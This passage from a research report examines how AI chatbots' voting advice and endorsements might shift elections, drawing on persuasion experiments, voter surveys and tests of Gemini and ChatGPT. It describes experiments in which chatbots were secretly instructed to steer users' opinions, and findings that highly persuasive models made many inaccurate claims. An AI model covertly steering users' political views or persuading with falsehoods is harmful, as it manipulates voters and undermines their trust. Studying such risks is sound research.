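The disagreements were systematic. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters, about one and a half times as often as the expert model did, although only 15% had voted for it. It hardly ever recommended the far-left Die Linke or the BSW, a small party that is hard to place on a left-right scale. The expert model matched about 5% of voters with Die Linke, but Gemini recommended it to under 2%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people the expert model had matched with the Christian Democrats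 or the liberal FDP. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may feature more heavily in the training data, or that Gemini may rate the Christian Democrats as more moderate on immigration than the experts do.

These figures don't measure the advice's effect on voters, because nobody in the survey saw Gemini's recommendations. The test was also artificial, since real users don't state their views as numbers on three issues, and a chatbot may draw on earlier conversations with them. The expert model is only a benchmark, and it too assigned the AfD more voters than the party had won in the sample. But other tests have found similar problems. Before Hungary's 2026 election, which the opposition party Tisza won decisively, researchers gave ChatGPT the profile of a voter who agreed with Tisza. It failed to recommend the party in 90% of cases, according to GMX.

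### How a small lean adds up

When many voters ask the same model for advice, its mistakes all push in the same direction, whereas the mistakes of many different friends would mostly cancel out. Suppose that a million people vote for mayor and 200,000 of them ask one assistant which candidate suits them. Their views are evenly divided, so a perfect match would send 100,000 to each candidate. The assistant leans slightly and recommends Ruiz to 110,000 and Hale to 90,000. If 6.7% of users switch to the candidate it names, as in the estimate for undecided British voters, Ruiz gains 7,370 votes from Hale and loses 6,030 to him. Her net gain is 1,340 votes, and Hale loses the same number, so her margin grows by 2,680 votes, or about 0.27 points.

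By the same arithmetic, an assistant that recommended Ruiz to all 200,000 would add about 2.7 points, ten times as much. A lean therefore moves few votes unless it is large or very many people ask. If a tenth of German voters had followed Gemini's advice at the same rate, its extra recommendations would have raised the AfD's share by less than a tenth of a point.

But the public verdict would probably not keep its full tenfold advantage. Everyone would know about it, so Hale's supporters could discount it, her campaign could answer it and reporters could ask the company to explain. A user who receives a personal recommendation, with reasons drawn from her own opinions, has no such warning and trusts it as she would a neutral source. Gemini's errors would be especially hard to spot because they mostly stayed within the political right. A conservative voter worried about immigration would not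 find it strange to be recommended the AfD instead of the Christian Democrats.

To detect the mayoral lean, someone would have to collect answers from many users with evenly divided views. It takes about 400 answers to tell a 55 to 45 split from an even one with reasonable confidence. Researchers can collect them using invented profiles, as they did in Hungary, but they would have to repeat the test whenever the company changed the model.

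## What experiments show about persuasion by AI

Sevi's team tested a chatbot that explained the parties' positions and took no side. Other researchers have run much larger experiments in which a chatbot argues for one side. These experiments show how far a few minutes of argument from an AI system can move a person's opinion. They are only indirect evidence about the effect of an endorsement, because participants heard an argument rather than a verdict and because researchers paid them to listen.

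### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran the experiments closest to a real election, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In late summer 2024 they asked 2,306 Americans to rate their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale and to explain it in writing. A chatbot received the explanation and was told to argue for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with it over about six minutes, then rated their preference again. They knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

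People who already supported the chatbot's candidate moved only slightly. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her. Sources disagree on how far Harris supporters moved towards Trump. Waldron gives 1.51 points, and Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* gives more than two. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives 2.3 points, but attributes that shift to Trump supporters and the larger one to Harris supporters.

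Most of these shifts changed no votes. A Trump supporter who moves from 90 to 86 on the scale still votes for Trump. Lisa Argyle, a political scientist who did not take part in the study, told Science News that such a conversation makes people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of the one they already support. Myers and Rosenbluth report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that 1 in 25 voters in the United States said the conversation had moved them from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them. The persuasion rate is 4% if that means 1 in 25 of those who did not already support the candidate, or 8% if it means 1 in 25 of all participants and half of them already agreed with the chatbot. The American newspaper endorsements of 2000 had persuasion rates of 2% to 6.5%.

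Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' elections in 2025. Opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points, and about 1 in 10 voters changed their stated choice. The largest shift in opinion, 10 to 14 points, came in an experiment with about 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade.

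This order, with the presidential race at the bottom and the ballot measure at the top, is what we would expect if persuasion works best on undecided voters. But the experiments also differed in country and date, so the order only weakly supports that explanation.

Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the American shift remained a month later, so a shift of 3.9 points would shrink to about 1.3. If changes in how people planned to vote faded at the same rate, fewer than 2 in 100 participants would still have planned to switch their vote after a month.

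### Compared with ordinary campaigning

These effects look larger when compared with what campaigns usually achieve. Kalla and Broockman (2018) reviewed 49 field experiments in *The minimal persuasive effects of campaign contact in general elections*, and Vargiu and Nai cite that review as evidence that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than 1 percentage point. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested advertisements in 59 randomised experiments and found small effects regardless of sponsor or audience.

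The pro-Harris chatbot's effect on Trump supporters was about four times that of television advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 elections, so the advertisements' effect was roughly 1 point on the same scale. The ratio is smaller on policy questions. Professional video advertisements usually move opinion by about 4.5 points, according to Smithsonian magazine, compared with 10 to 14 points for the conversations about psychedelics.

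The comparison favors the chatbot, because a six-minute conversation takes about twelve times as long as a thirty-second advertisement. The advertisement does better per minute of attention. A campaign can also show an advertisement to people who never asked for it, while a chatbot can only reach people who are willing to talk to it.

Chatbots have improved quickly compared with human persuaders. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, with a video of a human advocate arguing for immigration. They could not distinguish the two effects among 5,198 participants. By 2026 the best models were ahead. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, seven recent models outperformed standard campaign advertisements on two issues. *AI out-persuades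 expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared frontier models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Across nearly 20,000 conversations, the models moved people's views about 5 points further than the experts did, according to Tadepalli (2026) in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*.

The human experts in that experiment were typing to strangers, so they had none of the standing that Oprah Winfrey had with her audience or a party has with its members. The models argued more persuasively than these experts, but that does not show that people would adopt an opinion because a model endorsed it.

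### Facts, length and tailoring

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes these conversations persuasive. They collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes. The researchers then compared participants' opinions with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

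Each model received one of eight instructions at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and those told to present facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some well-regarded techniques did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories.

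Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, by about 0.3 points per claim. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. In conversations using that combination, the chatbot made about 22 claims, compared with 5.6 on average, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods do not seem to have helped, since one model told to use invented information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

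An endorsement may come with no facts, so it matters how much a chatbot can persuade without them. At 0.3 points per claim, 5.6 claims would account for only about 1.7 of the average 9.4 points. Lin and colleagues tested this more directly by forbidding a chatbot to use facts and evidence. Myers and Rosenbluth report that its persuasiveness fell by about half in one trial. The remaining effect did not come only from the chatbot's opinion, because a chatbot without facts can still answer objections, tell stories and appeal to values for several minutes.

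Researchers also disagree about the role of facts. In the *Benchmarking* experiments, instructing the AI to use information had no overall advantage. Conversations with a strong call to action tended to show larger shifts in opinion, while those with explicit sources and numbers did not. That would weakly suggest that an endorsement can persuade, since "vote for Ruiz" is a call to action. But Lin and colleagues found that explicit calls to vote were among the less persuasive of the 27 strategies they examined. Both findings are correlations across conversations, so neither establishes whether a call to action makes an AI more persuasive.

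In experiments, tailoring the argument to the listener has added little persuasive power. Giving the model information about a participant's opinions or background added about 0.4 points in the British experiments. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. An AI company that gave everyone the same reasons for its public verdict would therefore lose little persuasive power.

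Most people who heard about a public verdict would read a short text about it instead of discussing it with the assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues tested something similar by giving some participants a 200-word persuasive message written by a model. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than its message, which implies that the message moved opinion by about 7 points. Figures for the larger GPT-4.5 imply almost the same effect for its message. The messages thus had about two-thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation, at least among people with a reason to read them. If the news reported the assistant's main arguments along with its choice, those arguments might account for much of the persuasive effect.

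The figures of 7 and 10 points should not be applied to candidates in a presidential race. In part of their research, Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate public support so that opinion had room to move. In 2024, many American voters had long-settled opinions of Trump.

### From opinions to actions

Voting is an action, and people do not always act on a new opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which chatbots tried to persuade British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they submitted their name and email address on a separate website. In the first experiment, people whom the chatbots tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than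 people who had chatted about a neutral topic. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

Of eight strategies tested, instructing the AI to give information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting petition signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for all the techniques combined. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had.

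In an election, the equivalent of those extra signatures would be higher turnout among people who already preferred the endorsed candidate. Each extra voter would add half as much to the margin as a voter who switched candidates.

There is good reason to expect an endorsement to prompt much less action than the petition conversations did. Signing took a minute or two at the end of a conversation about the petition, whereas voting may take an hour and come weeks after the endorsement. Oregon's mailed guides, the British voting advice application and months of videos from progressive creators all failed to raise turnout.

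### Whether people defer to an AI source

Researchers can test whether people defer to an AI system by keeping an argument fixed and changing its apparent author. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) did this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model wrote it, told another that a human policy expert did, and told a third nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The labels did not significantly change this effect, although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it.

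Boissin and colleagues found a similar result with conversations. Their chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Waldron takes this as a sign that the messages themselves were persuasive and did not depend on any special authority people give AI.

Other evidence is less uniform. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites research in which an AI label made arguments less persuasive. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators had equal effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less effect on what people said they intended to do. A voting plan is an intention, so this is weak evidence that an AI's endorsement would change voting plans less than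 a human's.

The label "expert AI model" apparently made a message no more persuasive than no label did, although it should have if people treated AI as an authority. The simplest explanation is that the argument accounted for nearly all of the persuasion. If so, an AI system's endorsement would move few people who never saw its reasons.

That conclusion may go too far, because people rely on the source most when they have little other information. Everyone in the Gallegos experiment had a full argument to read, but a voter choosing between two unfamiliar candidates for county judge might know only which one her assistant prefers. With about 530 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect of the label.

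Distrust of an AI source has a clearer effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct an economic misconception that each of 2,144 Americans held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed. The strongest warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever belonged to that party.

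Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. Among people who had held the misconception firmly, 34.4% gave it up completely without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the strongest one. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, so they had not lost interest in the conversation.

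Almost three-quarters of the effect survived, a much larger share than distrusted sources kept in the Yale experiment of 1951. One reason may be that a short warning doesn't make people distrust ChatGPT as much as the Yale subjects distrusted *Pravda*. The subject matter probably helped too, since academic economists largely agree on these questions and a partisan chatbot could still be right about them. A preference between candidates contains no such fact for opponents to accept. An endorsement of a Democrat would also warn Republicans that the chatbot was on the other side. Opponents would probably discount an endorsement without arguments by more than 28%.

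### Assistants that lean without arguing

Some experiments test chatbots that have a political slant but are not openly used to persuade. Jillian Fisher and colleagues at the University of Washington asked Democrats and Republicans to make political decisions with help from an unmodified, a liberal or a conservative version of ChatGPT. Members of both parties leaned towards the bias of the version they used. Fisher told Science News that people may think of machines as less fallible than humans. Her research also suggests that users who know more about AI are harder to sway.

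Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, studied the effect of models' existing political lean by having participants discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with chatbots that had not been told to favour either. In a simulated vote, Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, a gain of 3.9 points in margin, or about 2 points in vote share. In an evenly split group, this implies a persuasion rate of about 4%, the same as the lower reading of the American result from Lin and colleagues.

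Both studies are early and tested models that developers have since replaced. They also had every participant discuss politics with the slanted assistant, which few users do in an ordinary week. Still, they suggest that an assistant can influence people without stating a preference or arguing forcefully, once the conversation has turned to a political choice.

### The missing test of a bare endorsement

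No published experiment appears to have measured how people's votes change when they learn only which side an AI system prefers. The British trial of a voting advice application comes close, because the application ranked one party first without arguing for it. But the ranking was based on each voter's own answers, which gave voters a reason to follow it that a public endorsement would not.

An experiment could fill this gap by showing each group of people an assistant's preference, its reasons, both or neither, but it would have to be large. Reliably detecting a 3-point effect in a close race takes about 4,400 people per group, and detecting a 1-point effect takes about 39,000. Asking people beforehand how they plan to vote would reduce these numbers.

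Until then, the persuasive conversations might serve as an upper limit. Six minutes of argument in the American presidential race had a persuasion rate of 4% to 8%, and removing the facts roughly halved the effect in one trial. A bare statement of preference should have less effect than several minutes of argument without facts, so its rate in such a race would be below 2% to 4%.

This limit holds only if voters give little weight to the assistant's own opinion, and nobody has tested whether they do. A chatbot that argues for Harris because a researcher told it to would make the same case whether or not she was the better choice, so only its arguments could give participants a reason to change their minds. An assistant that had always declined to choose and then endorsed Harris would be offering its own judgement. If voters respected that judgement, the endorsement could move people whom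 an instructed chatbot could not.

### From paid surveys to daily use

Experiments on persuasion have long produced larger effects than researchers find in ordinary life. Carl Hovland, who ran the Yale experiment on trusted and distrusted sources, wrote about the discrepancy in 1959. With chatbots, the most obvious cause is that people outside a study can talk about something else. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told Myers and Rosenbluth that it would be very hard to get people to engage with persuasive chatbots at all. Simon (2026) makes a similar point in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, and Tadepalli argues that models' persuasive power in studies has not carried over into the real world.

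The best measurement of this gap comes from the covert-steering experiment by Velez and colleagues, which tested both kinds of persuasion on the same people. The researchers told the chatbot to bring up universal basic income at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and it did so in about 3.4% of conversations. Over eight weeks, these remarks moved attitudes by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, about a tenth as far as one open conversation did. The 0.05-point shift is comparable to the effect of campaign advertisements on a candidate's popularity.

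Their further analyses help to divide the tenfold gap into parts.

| Form of persuasion | Effect on attitudes (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| One open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 |
| Covert arguments, among those who received one, with an opening in the final 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Covert arguments, among all who received at least one | 0.068 |
| Covert arguments, averaged over everyone in the steered group | 0.034 |

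Lack of exposure explains a factor of two, which is the difference between the last two rows. Fading may explain another factor of two, because the effect was about twice as large among people whose conversations had offered an opening to raise the subject in the day before the final survey. This is uncertain, since those people chose to discuss related subjects and may have differed from the rest. The messages themselves probably explain the remaining factor of about two and a half. Covert conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one, and the covert messages arrived while the user was thinking about something else.

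The third of participants whose conversations gave the chatbot the most natural openings for its brief remarks had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further. Participants who had trusted the chatbot beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

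Gentle steering worked better when people were already discussing the subject. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly told it to take a favourable view. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. This fits the results for slanted assistants. A user who asks about the mayoral race has already raised the subject, whereas the basic-income chatbot rarely found a chance to bring its subject up. An assistant's preference should therefore affect her more than a passing remark in a conversation about holiday plans would.

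Some users noticed even the covert version. Its users rated it 0.13 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them, and 0.12 higher on bias, than users of the unmodified chatbot rated theirs. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages and reported about as much trust. Participants rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them, and 1.28 higher on bias, than a conversation about autumn, but it moved their opinions ten times as far as the covert version did. People can recognise a chatbot as partisan and still find its arguments convincing, so an endorsement would not lose all its influence by being open.

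The open conversation would have shifted a vote on basic income by 21 percentage points, but it moved people's opinions by about half a point on a five-point scale, or 12% of the scale's length. The shift in votes was nearly twice as large because many people were close to the dividing line and because the researchers counted a neutral answer as a vote against. In the American presidential experiment, opinions shifted by up to 4% of the scale, and about 4% of voters changed their stated vote. The same shift in opinion wins more votes where more people are undecided.

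Several features of the experiment made covert persuasion easier than it would be in an election. Basic income is obscure compared with a presidential race, and politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have supported similar ideas. The researchers also paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

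Other features of the experiment may have reduced the effect. The researchers deliberately gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train the model to persuade, which a company could do. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks before the steering began, whereas many people have used ChatGPT for years. Participants also knew that a study might expose them to persuasive information. The researchers cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks after the first, because the covert effect was so small. They therefore did not measure how long the much larger effect of the open conversation lasted.

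## How many voters ask AI for advice, and what it tells them

The persuasion experiments paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot. How far their results apply to an election depends on how many voters do this without being paid, and on what the chatbot tells those who ask for help. The American midterm elections of November 2026 provide the best evidence so far on both questions.

### Who used chatbots in the midterms

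The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 American adults from 12 to 18 October 2026 and found that about half use chatbots, but only 8% were using them for information about the elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Of this 8%, 76% looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026).

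Forty percent of 8% is roughly 3% of adults, or about 8 million people. The 40% comes from only 427 respondents and has a margin of error of 5.7 points. Allowing for the uncertainty in both percentages, the true share of adults is probably between 2.5% and 4%.

Among adults under 50, 11% used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those aged 50 and over. Because older people vote at higher rates, the share among voters may be slightly lower than the share among adults. If people aged 50 and over cast 60% of the votes, the share among voters would be about 7%. But people who look up candidates are probably more likely to vote than others their age.

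An earlier poll suggested wider use. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of the 1,892 registered voters Change Research polled in May said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, while 58% said they were very unlikely to. People often don't do what they tell pollsters they will, which may explain why Pew's figure was lower. But Pew finished its survey more than two weeks before election day, so it missed anyone who first asked a chatbot with the ballot in front of them. The share of voters who had used a chatbot by the time they voted was probably between the two figures.

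### Whether the people who ask are persuadable

Undecided voters are the easiest to sway, but they seem less likely to ask AI for advice. In the Change Research poll, 9% of those undecided about which party to support for Congress expected to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican ones. The undecided were also less likely to use each of the other sources in the poll. Velez and colleagues expect the people who raise politics with a chatbot to be the most politically engaged, whose opinions are usually the hardest to change.

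That may be true of a Senate race, but it matters less further down the ballot, where even a committed Democrat may know nothing about either candidate for county judge. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most users who raised the elections wanted information rather than a decision, but that they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide in judicial races and ballot measures. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), several voters said they relied on chatbots for races with little news coverage.

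Requests for advice are therefore most common in the contests where an endorsement should have the most influence. If an average of 3% of adults ask, the share could be much lower for the Senate and higher for the county court, but no survey appears to have measured each contest separately.

### Shares of people and shares of conversations

Records of conversations give much smaller percentages than the surveys. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, which Velez and colleagues date to the end of September. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) uses data Anthropic released for April and May.

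| Period in 2026 | What the conversations were about | Share of US conversations with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Mainly politics and public records | about 0.5% |
| Late September | Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined | 5.75% |
| Late September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Late September | Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election day | Politics, broadly defined | about 10% |
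| Election day | Elections or voting | more than 5% |

The spring figure differs from the 5.75% mainly because it counts only conversations whose main subject was politics, while the 5.75% includes any that touched on politics or a social issue, including academic research and help with government services.

Pew's 8% and Anthropic's 0.51% are compatible, because people who ask a chatbot about the election also have many conversations with it about other topics. If 1,000 chatbot users each had 30 conversations in the weeks before an election, they would have 30,000 in total. Pew found that about 15% of chatbot users sought election information, which would be 150 people. If each of them had one conversation about the election, that would be 0.5% of the total.

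The figures for advice are harder to reconcile. By Pew's count, 60 of those 150 people would have sought suggestions about how to choose, or 0.2% of all conversations. Anthropic found 0.01%, one-twentieth of that. Wording probably explains part of the gap. Someone who asks what to look for in a sheriff is seeking suggestions about how to choose, but is not asking whom to vote for. Claude's users may also differ from other chatbot users, and late September was early for many people to think about their ballots.

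At Anthropic's rate, 3 of the 1,000 users would have asked directly for a recommendation. If half of adults use chatbots, that is about 0.15% of adults. This estimate is rough because it is based on only about 25 conversations (0.01% of 250,000), but the share of adults who ask a chatbot to name a candidate could be far below 3%.

Conversations about elections or voting were about ten times as common on election day as in late September, when about 2% of them asked for a recommendation. If that proportion stayed the same, such requests would have made up about 0.1% of all conversations on election day. The spring data also show a rise as voting approaches, but a smaller one. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimates that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%. Only 3% of the political conversations in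 those data ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation.

### How far people trust a chatbot with their vote

Many more people are open to asking for advice than have done so. In March 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 American adults how comfortable they would be using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for. Its *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that 63% were not comfortable, including 38% who were not at all comfortable. The other 37% were at least somewhat comfortable, about twelve times the share who sought such help in Pew's survey. People aged 30 to 49 were more likely to be comfortable (48%) than those aged 65 and over (22%).

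Most Republicans (59%) and Democrats (63%) were uncomfortable with letting a chatbot influence their vote. An AI company that endorsed a candidate would therefore start with roughly equal trust from both parties, unlike most newspapers.

Change Research asked whether AI tools or the candidates themselves gave more accurate information about candidates. Only 14% chose AI, while 36% chose the candidates, 14% rated them equally and 36% said neither was accurate. That is a poor result for AI, given how little Americans trust politicians, though some people may have chosen the candidates simply because candidates know their own positions best. The question was also about accuracy, and a voter can trust a chatbot's facts without trusting its preferences.

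In another Pew survey, 57% of people who had ever got news from chatbots said they encountered inaccurate information at least sometimes, according to Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*. Yet checking facts was one of the most common reasons for using a chatbot in the midterms. Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, a Korean analysis of the American surveys, argues that chatbots are becoming a way to judge whether other sources are right. A voter who already uses an assistant to check candidates' claims may find it a small step to ask which candidate is better.

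The discomfort Verasight found matters most among people who would only hear about an endorsement, because those who ask an AI for advice already trust it at least a little.

### Use in other countries

There is less evidence from outside the United States, and it concerns news more than voting. According to Lee, the *Digital News Report 2026*, an international survey, found that 14% of people in South Korea get news from chatbots every week, double the share a year earlier and above the worldwide average of 10%. People who get news from a chatbot may never ask it how to vote, so these figures indicate only how many could easily start asking.

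Voting advice applications are popular in the Netherlands and several Nordic countries, which suggests that people aren't generally reluctant to ask software for political advice. But those countries have many parties, so software that matches voters to parties is more useful there than it would be to an American choosing between a Democrat and a Republican for senator.

### What the companies allow

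The two developers' neutrality rules leave room for helping users choose. OpenAI wants users to stay in control of their political conversations with ChatGPT. It bans political advertising on ChatGPT and forbids customers from using its products for mass campaign messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. If ChatGPT endorsed a candidate to all its users, OpenAI would be doing nearly what it forbids its customers to do.

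Anthropic tests each model before release on how evenly it treats opposing political views. A model would score poorly if it defended one position at length and gave the other a single sentence. Two models from early 2026, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, scored 95% and 96%. A model that scores high is unlikely to publicly endorse a candidate, but it can treat both parties fairly and still tell a user which candidate fits the priorities she has described.

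### What chatbots say when users persist

Chatbots often refuse a direct request for a voting recommendation but help when the user rephrases it. *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, describes a woman in Los Angeles who photographed her ballot before the June primary and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined, but when she asked for links to respected progressive groups and for strategic options, it gave her voter guides and a description of each race.

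She cared most about the mayoral race, in which she wanted to keep the Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the general election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city councillor. Bass and Raman both advanced, and Pratt was eliminated.

This was clearly a recommendation, but the woman had supplied the goal. That largely replaced a question of values, who should be mayor, with a question of fact, which vote was most likely to stop Pratt. In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, she had less reason to wonder whether Claude shared her interests and could concentrate on whether it knew the answer. Claude had also sent her to progressive groups' voter guides, so any influence it had on the rest of her ballot came partly from these older endorsers.

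The article describes similar cases. A libertarian in Georgia asked ChatGPT which candidate in the state primary was the most libertarian. It would not pick one until he told it to use the candidates' voting histories, and then it suggested Brad Raffensperger, who was running for governor. A Californian facing 61 candidates for governor asked Claude which ones matched his values. He narrowed the field to two Democrats, asked Claude about strategy, and finished his ballot in under half an hour. A voter in Baltimore used Claude's summaries and checked some of the links, which took him an hour, compared with about 20 hours of work at the previous election.

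In a case that NPR described in October, ChatGPT helped a man in West Virginia go through his ballot for hours without recommending a candidate. He recalled that it had once refused to discuss politics with him. This time it said that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but that it could compare the candidates on criteria he chose.

Reporters look for striking examples, so these cases don't show how often chatbots recommend candidates. NPR's test in November was more systematic but very small. Four of the five chatbots supplied lists of candidates to vote for when NPR pushed them, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's report, which also covered factual errors about voting.

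Without such pressure, chatbots may say too little. Lee describes an audit by States United, a non-profit group, in which ChatGPT made no factual errors, but 88.9% of its answers about governors' races left out the list of candidates, which a voter would find on a printed ballot.

Commentators have started teaching people how to ask AI for voting advice. The Astral Codex Ten post *Use AI This Election* (2026) urged readers to research local races with AI and included a sample prompt. In it, the author told Claude that he was a centrist liberal who wanted more housing built, and named three political writers he liked. Prompts like this avoid most refusals because they ask the system to apply the user's opinions instead of its own.

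### Where the advice could still lean

These recommendations were all personal, so most of their effects on an election should cancel out. The Georgia libertarian and the Los Angeles progressive used the same kind of tool to find very different candidates. Some advice may not change a vote. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that supports what the user was already inclined to do, leaving her more confident but not better informed.

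A chatbot's advice can lean toward one candidate because of the material it finds. Velez told the *New York Times* that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Campaign strategists have noticed, and have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots tend to pick up, such as bullet points. If Ruiz's campaign did this and Hale's did not, an assistant could, without anyone at the AI company intending it, recommend Ruiz to more people than her policies justified, as Gemini did with the AfD among German voters.

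### People who ask and people who hear

Many more people would hear a public verdict than ask for advice. The groups below overlap, so their shares can't be added together.

| Audience | Share of American adults | How a public verdict would reach them |
|---|---|---|
| People who seek a chatbot's help in choosing | about 3% | With reasons, when they are deciding |
| People who use chatbots for election information | 8% | If they ask, or if the assistant mentions it |
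| People who use chatbots at all | about half | Only if the company displays it or they ask |
| People who hear of it through news or friends | not measured | Usually as a headline, without most of the reasons |

The first three rows cover all chatbots combined, so a single company's system would directly reach only part of each group. If half of the people who seek help choosing used that system, its endorsement would directly reach 1.5% of adults.

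AI summaries in search results could widen the direct audience. Eddy's December 2026 report, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% of American adults said they came across these summaries at least sometimes. In the Change Research poll, 62% of registered voters expected to use Google to learn about candidates, four times as many as expected to use a chatbot. Caucus AI cautions that nobody knows how many political searches produce a summary. But a company that put its endorsement in those summaries would reach many people who had never used a chatbot.

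No one appears to have surveyed how many people would hear about an AI endorsement through the news. In the same poll, 68% expected to learn about candidates from news articles and 62% from friends, family or colleagues, so an endorsement for president could easily reach most voters. An endorsement for county judge might get no coverage, in which case only people who asked the AI would know about it.

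The share of switched votes that comes from each audience therefore depends on the contest. If 60% of voters heard about a presidential endorsement and 3% asked the assistant about it, the first group would yield as many switched votes as the second even if its persuasion rate were only a twentieth as high. In a race for county judge, almost all the switched votes would come from people who asked.

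News of an AI endorsement could also send people to the assistant to ask for its reasons, much as Taylor Swift's post sent people to a voting website. Some would be opponents looking for mistakes, but Pew's 3% may still understate how many people would consult an assistant that had made an endorsement.

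## How taking sides reduces an endorser's credibility

An endorsement can win votes in one election but leave the endorser with less influence in the next. People who dislike the endorsement may also stop trusting the endorser on subjects unrelated to politics. An AI company has a lot of this trust to lose, because users rely on its assistant for help with things like tax forms and medical questions. The best measurement of this loss of trust comes from a scientific journal.

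### *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden

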